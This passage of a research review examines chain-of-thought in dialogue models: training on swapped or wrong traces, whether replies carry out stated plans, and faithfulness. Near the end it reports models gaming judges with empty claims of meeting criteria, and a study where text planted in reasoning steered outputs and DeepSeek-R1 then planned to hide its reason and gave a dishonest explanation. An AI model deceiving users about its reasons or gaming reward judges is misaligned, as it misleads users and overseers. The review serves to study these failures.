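The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but it solved about as many mazes as the model trained on correct traces. When the training used another kind of maze, the swapped-trace model solved 89% of similar mazes, compared with 56% for the correct-trace model. The advantage remained after retraining from a different random starting point.

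So these models didn't need traces that matched the maze. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the traces. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion swapped approached 100%, and they conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model trained on a mixture can't identify which traces are worth following. But they did not test filler, so the results don't separate the effect of extra text from that of format.

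The results changed when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already been pretrained, on 50,000 mazes with traces written in English.

| Traces in training | Wilson's | Kruskal's | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| From other mazes | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the first set, because training on swapped traces still made the model much better than it was before fine-tuning. But training on the paths alone improved it at least as much, so the swapped traces added nothing. Correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78% to 99%. These results are what the content explanation predicts, except on the drunkard's-walk mazes, where both kinds of trace did harm. This experiment is also the more relevant one for dialogue,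 since developers build dialogue models from pretrained ones.

### Filler and scrambled reasons

An older experiment did compare real reasons with filler. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned three small models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with reasons written by a larger model. For GPT-2, putting a row of identical placeholder tokens before the answer improved accuracy, sometimes substantially. The benefit stopped growing at about 11 tokens, shrank as more were added, and never matched that of real reasons.

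*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a much larger model on filler improved its accuracy by the same amount whether or not the model then wrote any filler. Extra text therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit of reasons, and perhaps none of it in some models.

Wadhwa and colleagues also shuffled the words within each reason. On one of their tests, GPT-2 scored 63% without reasons.

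| Position of the reason | Normal word order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 67% | 35% |
| After the answer | 71% | 70% |

Reasons worked better after the answer than before it for all three models on all three tests. A reason that follows the answer can help only by changing the network during training. Which words the reason contained mattered, but their order hardly did. A few words that strongly influenced the answer worked as well as the full reason, while words picked with Word2Vec, a simple measure of similarity between words, added less than one point.

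If the same happened in counselling, a thought containing "overwhelmed" and "reassure" might help train a model even if the sentence around those words made no sense. This is a guess, because the models in this experiment had at most 2 billion parameters and only had to choose an option.

### Wrong reasons with right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran something close to the wrong-strategy control on question answering. Each thought named the type of question and quoted the fact needed to answer it. For the wrong version, they chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

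One question asks where else a man worked while he was employed by a certain university. A Llama model trained on wrong thoughts cited a job he had held at an air force college several years earlier, then correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia.

The table shows the percentage of right answers for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on questions about overlapping dates (CoTemp), real web searches (MARCO) and short artificial stories (bAbI).

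| Thoughts in training | Dates, Qwen | Dates, Llama | Searches, Qwen | Searches, Llama | Stories, Qwen | Stories, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 44.7 | 3.4 | 33.4 | 97.9 | 96.5 |
| Correct | 52.9 | 39.6 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Wrong | 63.9 | 45.6 | 20.3 | 28.9 | 95.2 | 86.2 |

Models trained on wrong thoughts scored highest on dates, those trained on correct thoughts scored highest on searches, and those trained without thoughts scored highest on stories. When Bhambri and colleagues repeated the test on dates with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 82.9% when trained without thoughts, 82.0% with correct ones and 79.3% with wrong ones. They suggest that models trained on wrong thoughts learn the pattern of a thought followed by an answer and ignore what the thought means.

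Some of the "wrong" thoughts may have been right. After training on them, Qwen still quoted the right fact for 57% of the questions about dates and Llama for 74%. A model that had seen only wrong facts should rarely do that, so either the scoring was lenient or some of the "wrong" facts were right. The stories are the cleanest of the three tests, because both models quoted the right fact 0% of the time. Llama scored 8 points lower on the stories with wrong thoughts than with correct ones, while Qwen scored almost the same. But neither kind of thought improved on plain fine-tuning, so there was little benefit from reasoning that wrong content could have removed.

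Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on the long, rambling thoughts of DeepSeek-R1. All but one of the models answered most accurately when trained on these thoughts, although people rated the thoughts as the hardest to follow. So thoughts that reviewers find clear are not necessarily better training data.

### Arithmetic, and right answers with invalid reasoning

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems, such as working out how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have. A program can check the whole trace because the quantities each step should use are known. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

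| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

Within the training range, a model trained without traces solved 88% of problems, while the model trained on swapped traces solved 82%, a result Puduppully and colleagues stress. Most of these problems are short. On longer problems, where reasoning was necessary, the swapped traces didn't help, even when their length matched that of the real ones. Unlike in the mazes, neither extra text nor format can explain the benefit of the correct traces.

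The scrambled traces show that a trace can be useful without being valid. When the first 10% of sentences in each trace were scrambled, the model did as well as it did with correct traces, even on the longest problems, although none of the traces it wrote passed the check. Most of each scrambled trace was still intact, and the model evidently used that part.

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Of its right answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no visible mistake in form or arithmetic and failed only because they didn't match the problem. For example, a trace might add the number of manatees instead of the number of glands and still reach the right total because both are 21.

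These failures show that a right answer becomes weaker evidence of sound reasoning as problems differ more from the training data. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the failures don't show the model reached its answers without useful reasoning. In counselling, where no program can check a thought against the facts, a reviewer might similarly trust a thought too much because the reply after it is good.

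### When wrong reasoning does harm

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) found a much larger effect of correctness. Their method, ReGiFT, trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning about ordinary reading-comprehension questions. They then tested whether the trained model relied on stereotypes. Some test passages don't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of guessing from a person's age, religion or nationality.

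The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the questions about religion.

| Training data | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Right answers without reasoning | 65.8% |
| Reasoning that led to right answers | 87.3% |
| All reasoning | 72.4% |
| Reasoning that led to wrong answers | 13.4% |

Kabra and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the correctness of the reasoning matters. But they judged each piece of reasoning only by its final answer, so the model trained on incorrect reasoning also trained on wrong answers, which would lower its score even if the reasoning had no effect. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, they would have had to pair the incorrect reasoning with right answers, as Bhambri and colleagues did. The gain from 65.8% to 87.3% shows that adding reasoning helped, but that comparison is again between reasoning and no reasoning.

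Better evidence comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 4,618 mathematics problems, each with a long thought followed by a written solution, and damaged the training data in various ways. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
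| Correct thoughts | 66.3 |
| Thoughts leading to wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Every step of the thought in random order | 56.1 |
| Thought deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |
| Every step replaced by one from another problem | 44.5 |

They conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and its content hardly does. That is true up to a point for details such as individual numbers, though randomising every digit reduced the score to 2.7. But a step taken from another problem has the wrong content and also breaks the structure, and thoughts made of such steps did no better than no thoughts. The model could tolerate mistakes as long as the reasoning was about the right problem.

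This experiment also shows that training on wrong answers need not be disastrous, although it was for Kabra and colleagues. A long mathematical solution contains many useful steps even if its final answer is wrong, whereas a short answer about a passage is either right or wrong.

Irrelevant reasoning may also have different effects from inaccurate reasoning. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes a test with three worked examples in a prompt, without any training. Swapping the reasons between the examples did less damage than adding misleading steps to them.

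### From one answer to many acceptable replies

Conversation differs from these tasks in what a thought can contribute. Wilson's algorithm produces mazes without loops, so only one direct path connects the start to the goal. Each arithmetic problem also has only one answer. In both tasks, the context determines the reply, so a thought can only help the model work it out.

In a conversation, the thought can also determine which of several good replies comes next. If tutors are evenly split between asking about the multiplication and asking about the addition, knowing which step the tutor wanted to check doubles the probability of the tutor's actual question, while a swapped thought doesn't raise it. The maze and arithmetic experiments couldn't have detected this kind of benefit.

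Raters might not detect it either. A model trained on swapped thoughts could learn to ignore them and ask each question half the time. Both questions are reasonable, so its replies could be as good as those of a model trained on real thoughts. But it would lose the connection between thought and reply, which matters to anyone who wants to steer the model by editing its thoughts or predict its behaviour by reading them.

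Conversation probably requires less extra computation. Finding a path through a large maze may take hundreds of search steps, but a supporter who has recognised that someone feels ashamed needs few further steps to choose reassurance. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports that training on reasons helps considerably with some difficult tasks, but helps less with simpler ones or even distracts the model. If the same pattern holds in dialogue, annotations should be most useful for turns that need a diagnosis, such as working out how a pupil reached 99, and least useful for greetings.

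Format could matter more in conversation than in mathematics. A block of text about feelings may lead a model to write a warmer, longer reply even if it describes the wrong feelings, and raters may prefer that reply. Tone doesn't affect a program that checks a path through a maze. Swapped thoughts are therefore a more important control in dialogue research, although the evidence that they can work as well as real ones comes mainly from mazes.

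### The missing dialogue experiment

No dialogue study appears to have trained one model on real thoughts and another on swapped or deliberately wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues only removed parts of the reasoning. *AURAL* (2026) pairs thoughts with replies from other conversations, but only to test a judge model.

The closest experiment changed the strategy at run time. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* trained a small model to write a strategy label before each reply. People then talked to two versions, one that predicted the label and one that drew it at random, in proportion to how often each strategy appears in ESConv. In 100 comparisons, people preferred the version that predicted labels 56 times and the random one 36 times. The advantage was clearest for suggestions (48 to 27) and too small to be reliable for comforting (47 to 39).

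The right strategy at the right time therefore made a difference to the people in the conversation. The format was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the result. The model with predicted labels also beat a model trained without labels by 51 to 34, a similar margin, which suggests that random labels were about as good as none. But both labelled versions used a model trained on correct labels. Like Wang and colleagues' test of random decisions in GPT-4's prompt, the experiment shows that a model follows a bad choice when given one, but not what it would have learned from bad labels in training.

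The missing experiment would be easy to run with existing data, since swapping thoughts requires no new annotation, but its result would be harder to measure. If the content of the reasoning accounted for the whole 2.3-point gain in strategy accuracy that Zhu and colleagues obtained from fine-tuning on reasoning, a test would need almost 6,000 turns for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the turns are independent. Their test set probably contains about half that many.

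Researchers could also swap thoughts only between turns with the same strategy. For example, a tutor's thought about one pupil's careless slip would be paired with a question meant to find another pupil's slip. If a model trained on the swapped thoughts did as well as one trained on the real ones, the strategy alone would be enough, and a short label might replace the free text. Worse results would suggest that the details about the particular pupil are worth writing down.

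## Whether the reply carries out the stated plan

Plan consistency is the weakest requirement for a model's thoughts to be a guide to its behaviour, since the reply only has to carry out the plan stated in the thought. It is also the easiest to check, because the checker needs only the thought and the reply. Suppose a tutoring model plans in its thought to find out whether a pupil who answered 99 made a mistake in the multiplication or the addition, but then replies, "The answer is 56." A reader can see the mismatch without knowing how the model works or what a good tutor would have said.

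### Classifiers, raters and judges

Researchers can measure plan consistency with a strategy classifier, a program that assigns each reply one or more strategies from a fixed list. They then check whether those include the strategy named in the thought. *HEART* (2026), which compares people and language models as emotional supporters, used a language model prompted to apply 15 such labels. The model's F1 score against the human consensus was 0.86 out of 1. It did best on reflective statements (0.93) and worst on categories that are hard to tell apart, such as managing stress and general suggestions (0.78).

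Classifier errors limit how accurately a consistency score measures whether a model follows its plan. If a classifier recognised the planned strategy in 86% of the replies that used it, a model that always followed its plan would score only 86%. The labels are also too broad to show some departures from the plan. A tutor who plans to ask about the multiplication but asks about the addition instead will be counted as consistent, because both are questions.

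Human raters can compare a reply with a plan written in free text, and annotators found that 85% of ESCoT's replies matched their strategy. But people disagree even about simple plans. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had four people judge whether a driving model's path matched the manoeuvre it had announced, such as turning right. The four raters' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.60.

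Most recent studies use another language model as the judge. In *MOCC-R1*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had the judge rate counselling replies on four levels. A reply is rated "full" if it clearly carries out the planned action, "substantial" if the core of the action is there, even if brief or generic, "weak" if it only points in the intended direction, and "none" if it ignores or contradicts the plan. In borderline cases the judge has to choose the lower level.

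A judge checking whether a reply carries out its plan will pass almost any reply if the plan is vague. A vague plan can also lower the score when the check has to tell one plan from another. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had a language model write arguments about plastic pollution on assigned topics. The model kept to specific topics, such as the failure of recycling systems, in 87.8% of steps, but to general ones, such as justice and fairness, in only 49.8%. The general topics overlapped with many of the arguments, which made it harder to keep the model on topic and to verify that it had stayed there.

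A judge may also accept a reply that only restates the plan. If the tutor plans to find the pupil's mistake, the reply "Let's find out where you slipped!" repeats the plan without asking the pupil anything. The judge in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) is prompted to assess, among other things, whether a reply covers the key points of the strategy, and a restatement could meet that criterion.

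Models can learn to exploit this weakness when the judge's score is their reward. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the judge's criteria without giving the required explanation, and the judge could still score these answers highly. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar problem "vacuous credit", where a judge rewards empty assurances. Neither paper is about plans, but one remedy in *OPD Before RL* would suit checking whether a reply carries out its plan. The judge has to quote the passage that meets each criterion, and the answer loses credit if the quotation is missing or contains only a heading. In the tutor's echo, the judge would find no question about either step to quote.

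### Plans with somebody else's reply

The best way to test whether a judge is too lenient is to give it replies that weren't written for the plan. *AURAL*, which presents a method for building voice assistants that reason quickly, includes such a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash generated the training data from recorded remarks. For each remark, it described how the voice sounded and what the speaker needed, wrote a plan, and then wrote a reply. In one example, a speaker announces a promotion in a low, slow voice. The plan is to acknowledge how heavy the news feels and ask what makes it daunting, and the reply does both.

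The researchers asked a judge model whether the reply in each of 300 dialogue examples carried out its stated plan. They then repeated the test, replacing each reply with one chosen at random from another example.

| Reply | Fully carries out the plan | Partly | Contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 91.3% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| From another example | 6.0% | 31.0% | 63.0% |

The 91.3% means little without the second row, because a judge that approved of nearly everything would also produce it. Let c be the share of replies that really carry out their plans, and f the share of unrelated replies that the judge accepts anyway. If the judge accepts every genuine match, its score will be:

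score = c + f · (1 − c)

With a score of 0.913 and a false acceptance rate (f) of 0.06, the share of replies that carried out their plans (c) is about 0.91, so false acceptances hardly affect the estimate. If the judge had accepted 80% of the random replies, the same score would imply that only 57% of the replies carried out their plans. The result of the test is therefore the 85-point difference between the two rows, which shows that the plans were specific enough to exclude most replies and that the judge rejected replies that didn't fit.

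Random replies are an easy control, though. If the plan is about a promotion, the judge can reject a reply about somebody's phone on topic alone. A cheerful message of congratulations would have been a harder test, because it fits the speaker's words but goes against the plan. The judge still found that 31% of the random replies partly carried out the plan, probably because many plans include a step such as acknowledging a feeling.

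This test measures the quality of training data, not the behaviour of a trained model. The researchers told Gemini to write a reply that carries out the plan, and they filtered the examples for consistency before the test, so a high score is unsurprising. The finished AURAL model reasons in numerical states instead of words, so it produces no written plan to check. The researchers also wanted to know whether the plan shaped the reply or only described it afterwards. Their test can't distinguish the two, because a plan written to describe a finished reply would match it at least as well.

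### Consistent data, inconsistent model

Zheng and colleagues checked the output of a trained model. They collected 482 recorded sessions with qualified counsellors and had a language model annotate the counsellors' turns. This model first described the client's state without seeing the counsellor's reply, then used the reply to work out the plan. A second model checked, among other things, that the reply carried out the plan and that the annotation didn't reveal the reply's wording. Only annotations that passed every check became training data for Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

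In about 40% of cases, either the fine-tuned model's plan didn't follow from the client's situation or its reply didn't carry out the plan, even though all its training examples were consistent. Further training that rewarded only the quality of the reply didn't help. Afterward, 59.9% of replies carried out their plans, according to GPT-5.5.

Some of the gap may be due to a stricter judge, since a different model had checked the training data, and Zheng and colleagues report no control with mismatched replies. But at least some of the failures are clear. In one, the plan was to ask a client how often he drinks before moving on to treatment, but the reply went straight to what might help in therapy. A check on training data, such as AURAL's, therefore does not replace a check on the model.

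### Where poker players depart from their reasoning

Some apparent mismatches come from how researchers read the reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker, choosing whether to fold, check, call or raise. One program searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last one it found as the conclusion. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its conclusion in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%.

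However, a player who thinks through a hand mentions several actions, including rejected ones, and the program often picked the wrong one. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's answers. When Wang read the conclusion from a labelled line that the models had to write, the mismatch fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini, and was 1.4% for a third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner. So the models almost always did what they had concluded, though this is a modest achievement because the labelled line came just before the action and used the same few words.

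The larger gap lay between the reasoning and the conclusion. In a further test, the models also wrote down their equity (their estimated chance of winning) and the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that cost. They then restated a rule from their instructions:

- Fold if the equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if the equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
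- Otherwise call.

In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Errors like this, in which Haiku's action contradicted its own numbers and rule, occurred in 11.3% of its decisions. They made up a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify, and the rest were poor estimates of equity or close decisions. Haiku was too cautious in all but one of the 218 errors. In a separate run, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner made them in 3.1% of its decisions.

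Haiku's calls may not have been bad poker, since Wang uses the rule as a fixed reference and not as ideal play. But the numbers and the rule evidently didn't determine those calls, and comparing only the conclusion with the action would not have revealed this. Similarly, a tutoring model could decide that the pupil who wrote 99 must have added first, plan a hint about the order of operations, and give that hint. The reply would carry out the plan, but the diagnosis would be wrong because adding first gives 66.

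The counselling model had the opposite weakness. Its plans suited the client's situation in 84.8% of cases, but its replies carried them out in only 59.9%. The two studies differ in their models and in how they judge a match, but the tasks probably matter too. A poker player who has decided to raise only has to repeat the word, while a counsellor who has decided to point out an inner conflict has to find a sentence that does so. The near-perfect consistency in poker is therefore weak evidence that replies in dialogue will follow their plans.

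### More elaborate reasoning

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports a slight tendency for more elaborate reasoning to go with less consistency. The researchers adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. In 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps, eight language models could give up waiting at any step. The researchers analysed 13,780 of the explanations that models wrote just before giving up.

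Reasoning density was the number of words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words. An explanation counted as contradicting itself if it contained both a phrase in favour of waiting and one in favour of eating. From the quarter of explanations with the lowest density to the quarter with the highest, the share that contradicted themselves was 0.43%, 1.54%, 1.15% and 1.89%. The overall rank correlation between density and contradiction was only 0.04.

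Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that elaborate reasoning doesn't indicate reliability. The warning is fair, but their result doesn't show that reasoning causes contradictions. "It would be better to wait, but I'll eat it" counts as a contradiction, and its "but" and "would" also raise the measured density of reasoning, so the two measures are partly linked by definition. Differences between models may explain more of the pattern. Devstral wrote 9% of the explanations but, judging by the published rates, about a third of the contradictory ones, and its density was among the highest. The study also covers only runs in which the model gave up, and it looks for contradictions within an explanation, not between a plan and an action.

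### Rewarding consistency

If training data alone don't make a model follow its plans, developers can reward it for doing so. Zheng and colleagues multiplied the reward for a good reply by a factor that depended on consistency:

reward = quality · (0.5 + 0.5 · s)

A judge scored how well the plan fitted the client and how well the reply carried out the plan, and s is the lower of the two scores. The possible scores were 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so a reply that only weakly carried out its plan kept at most 65% of its reward. Training with this reward raised the share of replies that carried out their plans from 59.9% to 89.0%. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students compared 300 pairs of outputs and found the new model more consistent in 76% and less consistent in 12%, and more helpful in 67% and less helpful in 10%.

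A model can also earn such a reward by choosing plans that are easy to carry out. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a client has said that drinking causes no social problems. The counsellor asked whether the client had given up any important activities because of alcohol. The new model planned to repeat back that there were no social problems, and did so. Its reply matched the plan but brought out no new information about the client.

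Foutter and colleagues found that consistency can have a drawback. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then outputs a path. They trained a second model to check five links, from the camera image to the path, and used its output as an extra reward. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on American data. A lower path error means the path was closer to a human driver's.

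| Training | Path error | Path matches manoeuvre | Path matches justification | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.117 | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.169 | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.324 | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

The consistency reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 points, but it also raised the path error by 3.7%. One possible reason is that a model that doesn't follow its stated plan can still drive correctly when the plan is wrong. Forcing the path to match the plan makes the driving worse in those cases. A tutoring model that pairs a poor diagnosis with a sensible habitual reply could get worse in the same way.

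Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the data for the checking model and also scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect how Gemini judges consistency. However, it agreed with the majority of human raters on whether the path matched the manoeuvre in 83 of 94 examples. Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistency would help most with rare dangers, and they added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The consistent model recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model rewarded only for accurate paths. These counts are too small to show that consistency helps most with rare dangers.

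### When plan and reply both follow from the context

A model might not be using its plans even if its replies always carried them out. A distressed client usually needs reassurance, and a model could learn separately to plan reassurance and to give it. Suppose 95% of its plans and 95% of its replies in such situations include reassurance, and neither affects the other. The plan and the reply would still both include it about 90% of the time. Foutter and colleagues make the same point about driving, where a model could write reasoning that is perfectly consistent with its path but calculate the path without using that reasoning.

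A reply may match its plan because both fit the same conversation. AURAL's control can't rule this out, because its random replies came from other conversations. Experiments that change the thought can rule it out, but a simpler comparison would pair each plan with a reply that the same model generated for the same conversation without access to the plan. If those replies carried out the plan almost as often, most of the agreement would come from the conversation. That share can be large. Most of CICERO's messages agreed with its plan even when its dialogue model was given only the board.

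## Whether the stated reasoning produces the reply

A tutoring model can write that a pupil seems to be guessing, plan an easier question and then ask one, even if the plan did not affect its choice. It might ask easier questions after most wrong answers, whatever it writes about the pupil. A developer who relied on the stated reasoning to predict how the model would treat the next pupil would then often be wrong.

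A faithful thought must have influence, meaning that changing it changes the reply, and be complete, meaning that it includes what drove the reply. A thought can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose a pupil's spelling mistakes lead the model to conclude that the pupil is guessing, but its thought mentions only the wrong answer. The thought leads to an easier question, so it has influence but is incomplete. A thought could also list everything that mattered to the choice but have no influence, because the model would have asked the same question without writing it.

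Some definitions of faithfulness are stricter. *CASE* (2026) counts a decision as faithful only if the prompt affects the answer entirely through the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same path using two conditions, sufficiency (the reasoning determines the answer) and necessity (the answer depends causally on the reasoning). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and how they relate.

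A reasonable standard is that the thought should determine the kind of move the model makes and include anything that would have led to a different move. Full mediation, in which the conversation affects the reply only through the thought, is too strict because a good reply takes names, numbers and tone directly from what the other person said.

### Two skills learned separately

Fine-tuning on annotated turns can produce a model that states the annotator's reasons but doesn't use them to choose its reply. The reply term of the training objective, log p(y | x, z), is conditioned on the conversation x as well as the thought z. If the conversation alone is enough to predict the reply, the model can ignore the thought without increasing its loss.

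*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a small model trained on a larger model's reasons may treat producing the reason and producing the answer as independent processes, because many questions contain shortcuts to their answers. A counselling model could similarly learn that "I feel like a failure" calls for reassurance, and separately learn that an annotator would mention shame.

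Which thoughts a model learns to use depends on how the annotator wrote them. A model that fitted its data perfectly would use a thought only as far as it helped predict the reply better than the conversation alone. An annotator who never sees the reply and doesn't know the speaker's mind can't add information that would help, so pairing those thoughts with real replies would teach such a model to ignore them. Thoughts that leak the reply help a lot with prediction, so the model learns to rely on them, but at run time it can only guess at them. A thought recorded by the speaker avoids both problems, since it can contain a decision that the conversation doesn't reveal. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, and may use even a redundant thought because it gathers scattered facts in one place.

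Training on another model's reasoning doesn't always lead to recitation. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared each model's answers before and after it wrote out its reasoning, using multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning changed their answers 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-following models and 24% for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reasoning before its own answers, so the reasoning may have led to them. Training on rationales written after a counsellor had already replied might not have the same effect.

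### Replacing the thought

One way to measure influence is to replace a model's thought with another plausible one and see how much less likely its reply becomes:

influence = E[log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x, z′)]

Here z and y are the model's own thought and reply, and z′ is a different thought the model might have written for the same conversation. E is the average over conversations, thoughts and replies.

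When the pupil answers 99 to 6 times 9 + 2, two tutoring models both write in their thoughts that they can't see where 99 came from and will take one step at a time. Both then ask, "What is 6 times 9?" The table gives the probability of that question after each model's own thought and after two replacement thoughts. All the numbers are invented.

| Thought before the reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
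| Its own: take one step at a time to find the slip | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The pupil is guessing, so ask how they got 99 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| The pupil added first, so hint at the order of operations | 0.20 | 0.30 |

For model A, the first replacement lowers the log-probability by log(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, and the second by log(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. The average is 1.39, a fourfold drop in probability. For model B, the drops are 0.07 and 0, an average of about 0.03, so model B hardly uses its thoughts. A test of plan consistency might not reveal this if the model nearly always wrote the first thought.

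The second replacement has a smaller effect on model A because a hint about the order of operations can lead to the same question. A single replacement can therefore make an influential thought appear to have no effect, so the measure averages over several replacements.

If the model generates all the thoughts and replies, the average can't be negative, and it is zero only if the choice of thought makes no difference. The average can be negative if the replies come from human transcripts, because a replacement thought may predict the human's words better than the model's own thought did.

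The replacement thoughts have to be plausible, because nonsense could make any sensible reply less likely. The score depends on the reply's exact words, so a thought that changes only its tone will still affect the score. To measure changes in strategy, a researcher should also generate new replies after each thought and count how often the kind of move changes. A low score may just mean that the situation allows only one sensible reply.

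Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a related measure, tracking the probability of a model's final answer as they added its reasoning one step at a time. For instruction-following models, the probability usually stayed flat on the easier tasks but changed on graduate-level science questions. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it rose, often sharply at the last step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. A dialogue test that averaged in greetings and thanks with harder turns could therefore understate how much thoughts influence the harder ones.

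Asking a model for more justification doesn't seem to make its stated steps more necessary to its answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the sentiment of short texts. When told to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the measured necessity of the steps barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Text planted in a model's thoughts

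Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether reasoning influences the reply by inserting text into the reasoning of three models. They wrote 50 requests for lists of five items, for which the models almost always included one particular item. One request was for the greatest scientists of the 20th century, where that item was Einstein. The inserted text was a first-person instruction to leave the item out, with a reason. For Einstein, the extreme reason was that he was human and the writer hated humans, and the plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name.

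The researchers generated 100 lists per request for each model and condition, then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the expected item. The table shows how often the lists included that item and how often the later answers gave the inserted reason.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
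| Item included, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason given when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason given when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The upper half of the table shows that text in the reasoning can steer a reply, since the request was the same each time. It is weaker evidence that reasons steer replies, because the inserted text contained an order as well as a reason. Qwen3-235B left the item out about equally often whether the reason was hatred of humanity or a mild concern about reputation, so the order probably caused most of the omissions. To test the reason separately, the researchers could have inserted only the concern about pseudo-science and let the model draw its own conclusion.

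The lower half of the table instead shows whether a model will later report why it gave a reply. The models often invented reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. The original reasoning was faithful in this respect. It contained the inserted text in full, and that text changed the list, so anyone who read the reasoning would have known why Einstein was missing. The models failed later, when they wrote a new thought and answer in response to another question.

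Hao and colleagues print two of these later thoughts in full. In one, DeepSeek-R1 refers back to its hatred of humanity, writes that the user must never know about it, and outlines a respectable explanation about dates. The dishonest answer that comes next follows this plan. In the other, the model describes the omission as a deliberately provocative choice and doesn't mention the hatred, so someone who read only that thought could miss the deception.

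The low rates need qualification. In both printed conversations, a background instruction told the model that its thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission, which may have encouraged concealment. The researchers also counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so vaguer admissions didn't count. And few real thoughts are as embarrassing as the extreme inserted ones. Still, DeepSeek-R1 left even the plausible reason out of most of its answers, and Qwen3-8B left it out of nearly all. Developers who want to know why a counselling model gave a reply should therefore read the thought that preceded it rather than rely on asking the model afterwards.

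### Tests for missing reasons

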